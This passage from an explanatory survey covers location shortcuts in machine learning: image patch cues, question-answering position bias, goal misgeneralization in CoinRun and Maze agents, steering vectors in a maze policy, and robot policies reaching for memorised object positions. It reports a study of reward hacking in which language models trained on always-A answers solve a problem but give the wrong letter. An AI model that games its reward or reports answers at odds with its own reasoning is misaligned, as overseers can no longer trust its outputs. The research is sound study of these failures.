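Unlike the network, people classified by shape in both conditions, and they did no better than chance from the patch alone. Another group saw figures with no consistent shape, so the patch was the only clue. The network learned this task with high accuracy, but people got just 17% right, when guessing would give 20%, so a fixed location is not an easy clue for every learner.

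### Location clues from the camera

An image can itself reveal location, however the network handles the image's borders. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) encountered this in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, which used self-supervised learning, where a network learns from labels that a program can compute from the images alone. They cut two patches out of a photograph and trained a convolutional network to predict which of eight directions led from the first patch to the second. They expected this to require recognising objects, since someone who sees a cat's ear and a cat's nose knows how they fit together. To prevent easier solutions, they left a gap of half a patch between the patches and shifted each one randomly by up to 7 pixels.

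The network learned an easier solution anyway. A lens bends different colours of light by different amounts, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the image slightly towards the centre. If it shrinks by a small fraction ε, a point at position r from the centre appears at (1 − ε)r in green and at r in red and blue. This leaves a coloured fringe of length εr pointing towards the centre, which the network can measure to get a patch's absolute position. From the positions of two patches, it can work out the direction from one to the other without recognising what they show.

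When Doersch and colleagues searched for patches that their network represented alike, they found that some patches matched others from the same part of the photograph, regardless of content. They then trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates directly. Its predictions were poor for most photographs, but on the best tenth its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. When the researchers removed the difference between green and magenta, the error on the best tenth rose to 0.321. Both errors are lower than they would be across all the photographs, but the rise confirms that colour supplied much of the information. Changing the padding would not have removed this colour clue, because the network received each patch as a separate image, and the patch's borders did not show where it had been in the photograph.

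### Location in text

Some question-answering models take a question and a passage and mark the words in the passage that answer the question. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained three such models on SQuAD, a standard dataset, using only the 28,263 of its 87,599 questions whose answers were in the first sentence. For comparison, they trained each model on a random sample of the same size. The scores are F1 on the ordinary test questions, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones.

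| Model | Random sample | First-sentence answers only |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.5 | 27.9 |
| BERT | 85.1 | 37.5 |
| XLNet | 88.3 | 45.3 |

After the skewed training, BERT scored 85.8 on questions with answers in the first sentence but 12.1 on the rest. Relative position encodings gave little protection, since XLNet uses them and lost 43 points, about as many as the other two models.

Ko and colleagues also cut each training passage down to its first sentence. The answers stayed at the same early positions, yet BERT's score on full test passages rose from 37.5 to 81.2. When a passage has only one sentence, knowing that the answer is in the first sentence doesn't eliminate any possible answers, so the model has to use the words. A consistent location therefore produces a shortcut only if it helps the model choose between possible answers.

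Language models can tie what they learn to particular indices even without such a skewed dataset. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, tested models with learned encodings by starting the numbering at a later index. With a shift of k, the vector for token i becomes

x_i = e_i + p_(i+k),

so the words and the offsets between them stay the same. The researchers then tested whether each model still gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. BART, GPT-2 and OPT did much worse after the shift, while RoBERTa was less affected. More than 70% of the sentences had their best perplexity under GPT-2 with no shift at all.

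Sinha and colleagues also continued training the models on three language tasks with shifts of 0, 100, 200 or 300, and then tested them with each shift. Performance dropped when the test shift differed from the training shift, even if the test shift was zero. This makes it less likely that the earlier failures occurred only because ordinary training includes nothing like a text that starts at index 100 with nothing before it. The method cannot test models with purely relative encodings, because the shift changes nothing for them.

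Newer language models are biased towards certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested this on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They put the correct answer at A in every question, then at B, C and D in turn. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter, in percentage points.

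| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Larger models were generally less biased, and a DeepSeek model that reasoned at length before answering showed almost no bias. But GPT-5.2, despite its size, still had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions, even with step-by-step reasoning.

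In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) deliberately produced a much stronger bias by training language models on 1,266 mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. They used reinforcement learning, but each question had one right option, as in ordinary classification. On new questions with shuffled options, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy.

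Some models still solved the problems but then gave the wrong letter. Qwen2.5-3B did this on 66% of questions when another language model judged the answers, but on 19% by a simple comparison of the final numbers. The true frequency is therefore uncertain, but both measures were far higher than after training on shuffled options. The shortcut also spread to other subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 77% of 50 MMLU questions, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options.

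In both studies the first option was always labelled A, so neither distinguishes a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter A. A model can always answer "A" without using any information about where the options are. Mishra and colleagues may also have encouraged this shortcut by first rewarding answers that were just a letter, before asking for any reasoning.

Uneven answer positions can also arise by accident. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that language models place the correct options unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions. Reward models, which score other models' answers during training, can add to the problem. Every reward model tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) was more accurate when the correct answer was in some positions than in others.

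### Why training favours location

Location can be easy to compute, constant across examples and perfectly reliable, and each of these properties affects how fast a network learns to use it. Take a classifier with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and suppose that location and content both indicate the label perfectly. Its score is

score = w_L · a_L · y + w_C · a_C · y,

where a_L and a_C are the strengths of the two signals and w_L and w_C are the weights it learns. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal and to the remaining error. If both weights start at zero, they grow in the ratio a_L : a_C, and the two parts of the score are in the ratio a_L² : a_C².

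If location is three times as strong as content, it supplies nine-tenths of the score. When the link with location reverses, the score becomes proportional to 1 − 9, with content contributing the 1 and location the −9. Its sign is then wrong for every example, even though the classifier has also learned something about content. This would explain why the networks in the red-green experiment did far worse than guessing. As the score grows during training, the remaining error shrinks and both weights almost stop changing, so the content weight doesn't catch up with the location weight.

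A model can also favour location because its signal is more constant than the object's. Suppose that location gives the same signal in every example, while the object comes in ten equally common forms, each with its own detector. Every example updates the location weight, but only a tenth of them update the weight for any one detector. If the signals are equally strong, the location weight grows ten times as fast and supplies 10/11 of the score on each image. This may be why a single pixel could outweigh a whole photograph, since the pixel hardly varied, whereas aeroplanes look different from one picture to the next.

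Perfect reliability matters because no training example penalises a shortcut that always works. Consistent with this, VGG-16 learned more about the objects when a tenth of the images lacked the pixel.

Experiments with clues other than location support the idea that networks tend to learn simple ones. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on images in which several clues were equally reliable, and found that the networks relied more on some, such as colour. It attributes this to simplicity, because far more settings of the weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one. "Near the top means class 1" is also a simple rule, so the finding may extend to location, but that is an inference. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, deep networks relied more on an easily extracted signal even when it was less reliable than another. Linear models mostly did not,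 so the calculation above leaves out part of what happens in deep networks.

More direct evidence comes from making the single-pixel clue harder to extract. When Malhotra, Evans and Bowers replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with fixed filters that suppress very fine detail, the network relied on the pixel much less.

The larger Qwen2.5 models didn't adopt the "always A" shortcut, though it was as simple and reliable for them as for the smaller ones. This is evidence against a general preference for location. One possible explanation is that the larger models could already solve most of the questions. The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average reward. If all the answers are correct, none is above average, so training changes a capable model little. But ability can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B could also solve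 most of the questions and still adopted the shortcut.

### When location is informative

In some tasks a model has to use location to get the right answer. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, measured how much this varies between datasets. They estimated how much a vision transformer's output depends on its positional encodings by shuffling them, and how much it depends on the image by replacing parts of the image with average values. Their measure, Position-SHAP, is the share due to the encodings:

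Position-SHAP = φ_P / (φ_P + φ_I),

where φ_P is the estimated contribution of the encodings and φ_I that of the image.

The share was low for EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures in which a river or motorway may lie anywhere. It was high for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that often show several digits, where the task is to name the middle one. Three sets of ordinary photographs fell in between, probably because photographers tend to centre their subject. Removing the encodings improved accuracy on EuroSAT but reduced it somewhat on the ordinary photographs and greatly on SVHN.

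Position-SHAP measures some use of relative position as well as location shortcuts, because a transformer also needs its position encodings to identify neighbouring patches. Bruintjes and van Gemert acknowledge that every image will therefore show some dependence on position. Comparing datasets is more informative than any single value.

Kayhan and van Gemert argue that a network should use location where it truly distinguishes the classes. They see the problem as accidental correlations, which are more likely when training data is scarce. Ko and colleagues take a stricter view of reading comprehension. They accept that using answer positions can raise scores on test data from the same source, but argue that models should not learn to use them, because the answers may be elsewhere in real passages.

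The disagreement is about whether the link between location and the correct answer will hold when people use the model. For SVHN it will, because the task is to identify the digit in the middle. For photographs it depends on who takes them, and for passages on who writes them. The training data can't show whether the link will hold, just as they couldn't in the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues.

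Even an ideal learner would use location in these circumstances. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers calculated what a learner with no prior preferences should conclude from their figures. When patch and shape conflicted, this learner favoured the patch, as the network did, because the presence of a coloured patch at one informative location and the absence of patches at the others together gave stronger evidence than the shape. But it also learned the shape and could classify figures accurately from shape alone, whereas the network did much worse without the patch.

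## What do game-playing agents learn when the goal is always in the same place?

A game-playing agent makes many moves in a row, so if it has learned to go where the reward used to be, it can use its other skills to get there. Langosco and colleagues showed this with two games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games in which a program generates new levels. The levels vary too much for an agent to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

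### CoinRun and Maze

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the round and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall. In the second game, Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The game normally puts the cheese in a random place, but the researchers fixed it in the top-right corner for training.

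Both agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimization, a standard actor-critic method. The network receives only the current picture and has no memory of earlier ones. A stack of convolutional layers processes the picture, then one read-out turns the result into the actor's action probabilities and another turns it into the critic's value estimate.

After training, the researchers tested the agents on new levels, with the coin and the cheese in random places that the agents could reach. The CoinRun agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, and the mouse went to the top-right corner. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reproduced the mouse's behaviour in their own maze game, where the corner was at the top left and the network received a grid of yes-or-no values instead of a picture.

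The coin had some influence on the CoinRun agent's moves, though usually not enough to stop the agent from running past it. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would still run into it on the way to the end. The trained agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would have.

### Wrong goal or plain failure?

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted a round as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, and as a capability failure if it died or got stuck before reaching either. Reaching the end takes the same jumping and dodging as in training, so an agent that gets there has kept its skills.

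One formal definition of goal-seeking, which compares goal-seeking agents with fixed policies (or "devices"), was tested on a 20 by 20 grid of squares. In the goal-seeking model, every open square is a possible goal. The agent makes the best move towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and a random move otherwise, and the model averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device chooses its move based only on the kind of square in front of it. For example, one device goes up when the way is clear and right when there is a wall ahead.

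Suppose that there are 400 possible goals, and that each of the 20 steps in a path is the single best of four moves towards one particular square. For that goal, the path has probability

∫₀¹ (1 − 3ε/4)²⁰ dε ≈ 4/63.

Dividing by 400 gives about 1 in 6,300. Twenty completely random moves would produce the same path about once in a trillion attempts. A path that heads consistently for one square is therefore strong evidence of goal-seeking, whether or not the reward is on that square.

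Langosco and colleagues applied the definition to four kinds of path. The middle columns give the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means the model fits the path better.

| Path | Goal-seeking model | Device model | Probability of goal-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
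| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition distinguishes goal-seeking from wandering, and low reward then identifies a goal-seeking agent as having the wrong goal. But the researchers generated these paths by rule instead of taking them from trained agents, so the test checks the definition, not how a trained mouse behaves. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The evidence of goal misgeneralization in CoinRun and Maze is that the agents reliably reached a particular place, or kept moving in a particular direction, after the reward had moved.

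### A direction or a place?

Langosco and colleagues describe the mouse's goal as a location proxy and the CoinRun agent's as a directional proxy. To check that the CoinRun agent was moving right rather than heading for the end wall, they made the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. In all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, the agent kept moving right and went through it.

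The critic had instead learned to assign high value to the end of a level. The researchers compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also calculated how strongly each pixel affected the estimate, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. When the agent approached a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor then moved on to places that the critic valued less.

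The actor and critic use the same convolutional layers, so this disagreement must come from how each read-out uses the shared features. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases, meaning that training inclines them towards different solutions. Their different tasks may explain why, though the experiments didn't test this. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, a coin 100 steps away is worth 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.0, and its value rises as the agent gets nearer. The critic therefore has to estimate how close the end is, and the end wall is a good cue. The actor only has to choose the next move, which in CoinRun is usually to the right.

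Whatever the cause, the critic's estimates don't reliably show what the actor will do. Someone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the right one.

They did not run a similar test on the mouse. A simple habit of moving up and right would not get it through most mazes, because the route often turns left or down. This favours a location proxy but doesn't rule out a more flexible preference for the upper right.

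### When the mouse goes to the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined what happens inside such an agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks, placing the cheese at a random open square within the top-right n by n squares of the maze, with a different n from 1 to 15 for each network. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It receives a 64 by 64 pixel image of the whole maze.

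With n = 1, going to the corner is enough to get the cheese. With n = 5, the mouse also has to find the cheese once it gets near the corner, but for most of the journey the route to the cheese is the same as the route to the corner. Training therefore rewarded the mouse for responding to cheese near the corner, but gave it almost no practice in choosing between the corner and cheese elsewhere.

The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route connects any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start together and split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes with cheese anywhere, then discarded those without a decision square and those with cheese in the top-right five by five squares. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The mouse trained with the cheese fixed in the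 corner behaves quite differently, although in small mazes the cheese is never far away.

The researchers then used logistic regression to predict from the layout whether the mouse would reach the cheese:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃))).

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The other letters are fitted constants. All three weights were negative, so the mouse was less likely to go to the cheese if any of these distances was greater.

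Predictions based on the three distances were right for 82.4% of the mazes not used for fitting. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right for 71.4%, so using the distances eliminated more than a third of the errors. The mouse picks each move at random, weighted by the network's action probabilities, so even a perfect account of the network could not predict every run.

Distance from the corner mattered most for these predictions. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other distances reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Mini and colleagues fitted the same formula to the networks with n from 3 to 15, and in all 13 the mouse was less likely to reach cheese far from the corner. The mouse therefore responded most to cheese near where the cheese usually was.

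Of the three distances, the straight-line distance to the cheese has the least certain influence. The reward depends on the number of steps to the cheese, so a mouse that maximised reward would have no use for the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse more likely to pursue it, even if the route is long. But the straight-line distance and the number of steps usually rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In four of the 13 networks, the weight on straight-line distance was zero or had the opposite sign. In a separate statistical analysis, published as Peli and Alex, two of the researchers, Grietzer and Turner, found strong evidence for the other two distances but only weak evidence for this one. They also dismissed a fourth feature, the distance from the decision square to the corner region, as a statistical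 artifact.

### Channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network with 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. By eye, they identified 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was. When they moved the cheese in the picture, the high values moved with it.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour, researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and left the rest of the network to run as usual. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the agent's moves, even if the walls are different. At the decision squares of 200 mazes, the most likely move changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. The channels therefore carry mainly the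 location of the cheese, plus something else that also affects the moves.

A broader measure gave weaker support. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by 0.88% with cheese in the same place and by 1.26% with cheese in a random place. Swapping 11 other channels, chosen at random, changed them by 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively. Mini and colleagues describe this result as somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location. The average includes many squares where the cheese doesn't affect the best move, so it may hide large changes at a few important squares.

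The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. When they set one cell of a cheese-tracking channel to +5.5, far above its normal range, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that cell. But it sometimes ignored the false signal, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

To measure this effect, they took the direct route from the start to a target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its moves:

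P_path = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t).

For example, three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 have a product of 0.216 and a geometric mean of 0.6. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average over all targets was 0.647 when the researchers changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. These averages are not success rates, because if every move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow a 20-step route without a mistake only about once in 6,000 attempts.

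Putting real cheese on the target square drew the mouse there more often than changing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. With either method, the mouse was less likely to go to targets further from its usual route between the start and the top-right corner. Changing the activations raised the probability at every distance, but the probability without the change was lower for more distant targets. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

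### Removing the cheese, adding the corner

Mini and colleagues next changed all the activations in this layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start both times, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every later position of the mouse. At the start square, the subtraction gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. At other squares the match may not be exact, because the vector was computed with the mouse at the start square. Even so, across 100 mazes the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse usually headed towards the top right instead.

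Subtracting the vector seems to hide the cheese from the rest of the network, not to reduce a general tendency to seek it. It often produced the same behaviour as deleting the cheese from the picture, though not in every maze. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, perhaps because the network already detected the cheese.

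Alex Turner, who supervised the project, made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the highest open square on that side was closer to the top-right corner of the whole picture. (When a maze is smaller than the picture, walls fill the rest.) So Turner opened a path to the extreme top right of a maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the resulting "top-right vector" made the mouse go to the corner in several mazes where it had stopped short.

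The top-right vector transferred to other mazes better than the cheese vector did. A top-right vector taken from a large maze often worked in other mazes, although in one case it seemed to make the mouse go up and then right instead of all the way to the corner. Vectors from small mazes sometimes sent the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. Adding the vector at 20 times its normal strength disrupted the mouse's moves, and subtracting it had almost no effect.

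If the vector simply represented how strongly the corner attracts the mouse, subtracting it should have weakened that attraction. Adding it may instead make the later layers respond as if a path to the corner were open, in which case subtracting it would do little in a maze without such a path. On this reading, both vectors change what the network detects in the maze but not how it responds to cheese or open corners.

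When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Each change had roughly the same effect as it had alone, so the influences of the cheese and the corner are at least partly separate at this layer.

### Where the two influences meet

A later analysis of the same network found channels in the last convolutional layer that correspond to particular moves. One is high when the mouse should go up, and another when it should go right. These channels are reliable only when the cheese is in its training region. With cheese in that region, a strong "right" signal at a decision square pointed towards the cheese 98% of the time. With cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but this took it towards the cheese only 33% of the time and towards the corner 65% of the time.

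The failure is therefore visible near the network's output. The later layers respond to a "right" signal as they did in training, but the signal now often marks the route to the corner. Researchers tested whether the "up" channel contributes to the failure by setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese at the bottom right, where going up is seldom useful. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of mazes, compared with 40% before. The channel was responsible for some of the failures, but most remained. The experiment doesn't explain why the channel responds to the route to the corner.

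These results show that the network with n = 5 has both goals, in the sense that separate mechanisms draw the mouse to the cheese and to the top-right corner. The mouse goes to the cheese when the cheese is close to both the mouse and the corner, and otherwise it usually goes to the corner. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither and settles in a dead end, so even the two goals together don't fully describe its behaviour.

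This conclusion does not extend to the mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner square. According to Turner, that mouse never goes out of its way for cheese. In training, going to the corner always led it to the cheese, so it could learn to do only that.

The mouse with two goals may have learned first to head for the corner and only later to look for the cheese. The older habit would then have survived because, once the mouse found the cheese in nearly every training maze, little error was left to correct. Nobody has tested this on the maze network, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with coloured shapes. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object such as a red cross, then gave 96 of them a second stage of training, in which the goal was the same object for some agents and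 a different one for others. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

The agents' choices were consistent enough to summarise with a single score for each object, where the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

These scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the pairs that Brown and Young left out when fitting them. Agents that had gone through both stages were still attracted to the colour and shape of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents also learned less about the second goal's new feature.

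If location works the same way, an early habit of going to the corner would persist through later training and slow down learning about the cheese. But Brown and Young varied only colour and shape, and even the relative influence of those two features can differ between experiments. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, whereas a mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

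## Do robot policies reach for where the object used to be?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and outputs movements for a robot arm. In simulation, many VLAs reach for where the soup was in training, even when the camera shows it somewhere else, a habit like that of the maze mouse.

### How a VLA learns from demonstrations

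Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a transformer trained on images and text that can already find a named object in a picture. They add a component that produces movements, train the whole model on recordings of robots, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of particular tasks. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes several such designs. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, combines a vision-language model called PaliGemma with a smaller transformer, the action expert. Each action is seven numbers: a small displacement in three directions, a small rotation about three axes, and a gripper command. The model generates a short series of actions, the arm carries out some of them, and the model generates the next series from new images.

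Fine-tuning teaches the policy to copy the demonstrations and involves no reward. π0.5 uses a method called flow matching, which mixes a demonstrated series of actions a with random noise a₀:

a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a,

where t is between 0 and 1. The network receives this mixture, the images s and the instruction ℓ, and learns to predict a − a₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To act, it starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it arrives at a series of actions. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average

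v* = E[a − a₀ | a_t, t, s, ℓ].

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in this objective. If all the demonstrations for an instruction follow nearly the same path, the instruction alone almost determines the average, and the images add very little. So a policy that looks up a path by its instruction fits the data about as well as one that looks for the object.

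LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for VLAs, consists of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites of ten. The Object suite varies which item goes into the basket, the Spatial suite varies where a black bowl stands, the Goal suite sets different tasks in one scene, and the Long suite has longer tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks reuse the instructions, objects and backgrounds of the training tasks, and that only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. In the terms used for the maze agents, nearly every test is a non-distinguishing level, so a policy could score highly either by seeing the object or by remembering its place.

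### What happens when the object moves

LIBERO-PRO adds tests that change the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Models that succeed more than 90% of the time on standard LIBERO did far worse when the objects' positions changed. On the Goal suite, success fell to 0% for OpenVLA and π0 and to 38% for π0.5. Zhou and colleagues also moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding when it was moved more than 0.2 units (probably metres, the usual unit in such simulators), and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4.

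The researchers conclude that the high scores reflect rote memorisation. Low success rates alone don't establish this, because a policy could also see the moved object and fail to grasp it. Removing a bottle of salad dressing from the scene gave better evidence: the arm still went to the bottle's usual place and closed on nothing. But this is a single illustrated example, not a count over many attempts.

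*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change and built a benchmark of 10,030 tasks from those changes. The table gives success rates for four of the models, in percent.

| Model | Standard LIBERO | Changed layout | Moved camera | Changed starting pose of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
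| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 50.3 |

Moving the camera leaves every object in the same place on the table, so it would not affect an arm that followed a memorised path without using camera images. The large drops in that column show that the policies depend on the images, but not how the policies use them.

The layout tests either add unfamiliar objects or move the target. When Fei and colleagues tested these changes separately, five models performed well with the added objects but much worse when the target moved. The researchers call this a positional bias.

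The fall in the layout column is milder than in LIBERO-PRO, and much of the difference comes from the choice of test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on both benchmarks in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. It succeeded in 85.8% of the LIBERO-Plus layout tests but in only 16.6% of the LIBERO-PRO position tests for the Object suite. In these position tests, the target swaps places with another object 18 to 38 centimetres away, so there is still something to grasp where the target used to be. An overall robustness score can hide this failure. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a newer policy that scores 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall, 2.1 points above π0.5, but still lists large scene rearrangements as unsolved.

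### The scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut

To find out where the arm goes when it fails, Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed. They tested six VLAs on five tasks from the Object suite in two ways:

- They swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction.
- They kept the scene and asked for a different object in it.

The second test checks whether a policy has memorized a location for each scene or for each instruction. Suppose a scene normally comes with the instruction to pick up the soup, and the new instruction asks for the butter, which is also in the scene. In the butter's own demonstrations, it stood somewhere else. The arm goes to the soup's position if the policy memorized a location for the scene, to the butter's position in the demonstrations if it memorized one for the instruction, and to the butter's current position if it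 locates the butter itself.

| Model | Object moved: closed at its old place | New request: closed at the scene's usual place | New request: closed where the requested object stood in its own demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| TurboVLA | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| SmolVLA | 200 of 200 | 167 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| π0-FAST | 199 of 200 | 3 of 200 | 191 of 200 |
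| π0 | 197 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 197 of 200 |
| π0.5 | 121 of 200 | 36 of 200 | 157 of 200 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly follow a scene shortcut, in which the arm's target depends on how the scene looks and hardly at all on the instruction. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 mostly follow an instruction shortcut, in which the object's name sends the arm to a memorized location. Only π0.5 reached an object that had moved, in 42 of 200 attempts.

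The habit is stronger in some suites than in others. On the Spatial suite, where the target is always a black bowl, each of the six models first closed on the correct bowl in 71% to 90% of attempts after the objects had moved. Many of those attempts still failed later in the task.

A model that reaches for an object's old position may still detect the object in its new one. Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the words for an object to the image patches showing it in its new position. This attention was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5, and 0.8 to 1.5 times the average in the four other models they measured. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all start from PaliGemma, and the difference between them was already present before fine-tuning on LIBERO, so it arose during earlier training on robot data.

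### Cutting the paths from instruction to action

The attention measurements show that π0.5 represents the object's new position, but not that this representation affects the arm's movements. The instruction can influence π0.5's actions by two paths. On the indirect path, image tokens attend to the instruction, and the tokens that generate the actions (action tokens) attend to the image tokens. On the direct path, the action tokens attend to the instruction. Zhang and colleagues blocked each path by masking the relevant attention in every layer, and left the images and the instruction unchanged.

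The table counts task successes in all five tasks but reaches in only three. In the other two, the swap put the requested object where other tasks' targets stood in training, so the arm could have reached it from memory. Each row covers 200 attempts with the object moved.

| Path blocked | Closed on the moved object | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
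| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the path through the image eliminated π0.5's reaches to the moved object, so those reaches depended on the image. Blocking only the direct path more than doubled them, so that path had been steering the arm towards the object's old position. With both paths blocked, only 4 reaches to the moved object remained, which confirms that the additional reaches also depended on the path through the image.

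In unchanged scenes, the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct path blocked. When the object is in its usual place, both paths guide the arm to the same location, and π0.5 can do without the direct one. Training on such scenes does little to resolve the conflict between the paths, which appears only when the object moves.

Another test supports the idea that the direct path carries a remembered place. In scenes where the task was to pick up the orange juice, Zhang and colleagues blocked the path through the image and let the action tokens receive an instruction for a different object. The arm closed where that object had been during training in all 50 attempts, compared with 30 of 50 when the action tokens received no instruction.

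The direct path can't be the only reason the arm closes at the old place. With that path blocked, π0.5 still did so in 61 of 200 attempts. Blocking it in π0 barely changed the count, from 197 to 198. The two paths also overlap, because the action tokens attend to instruction tokens that have already attended to the image.

### Strengthening one path and weakening the other

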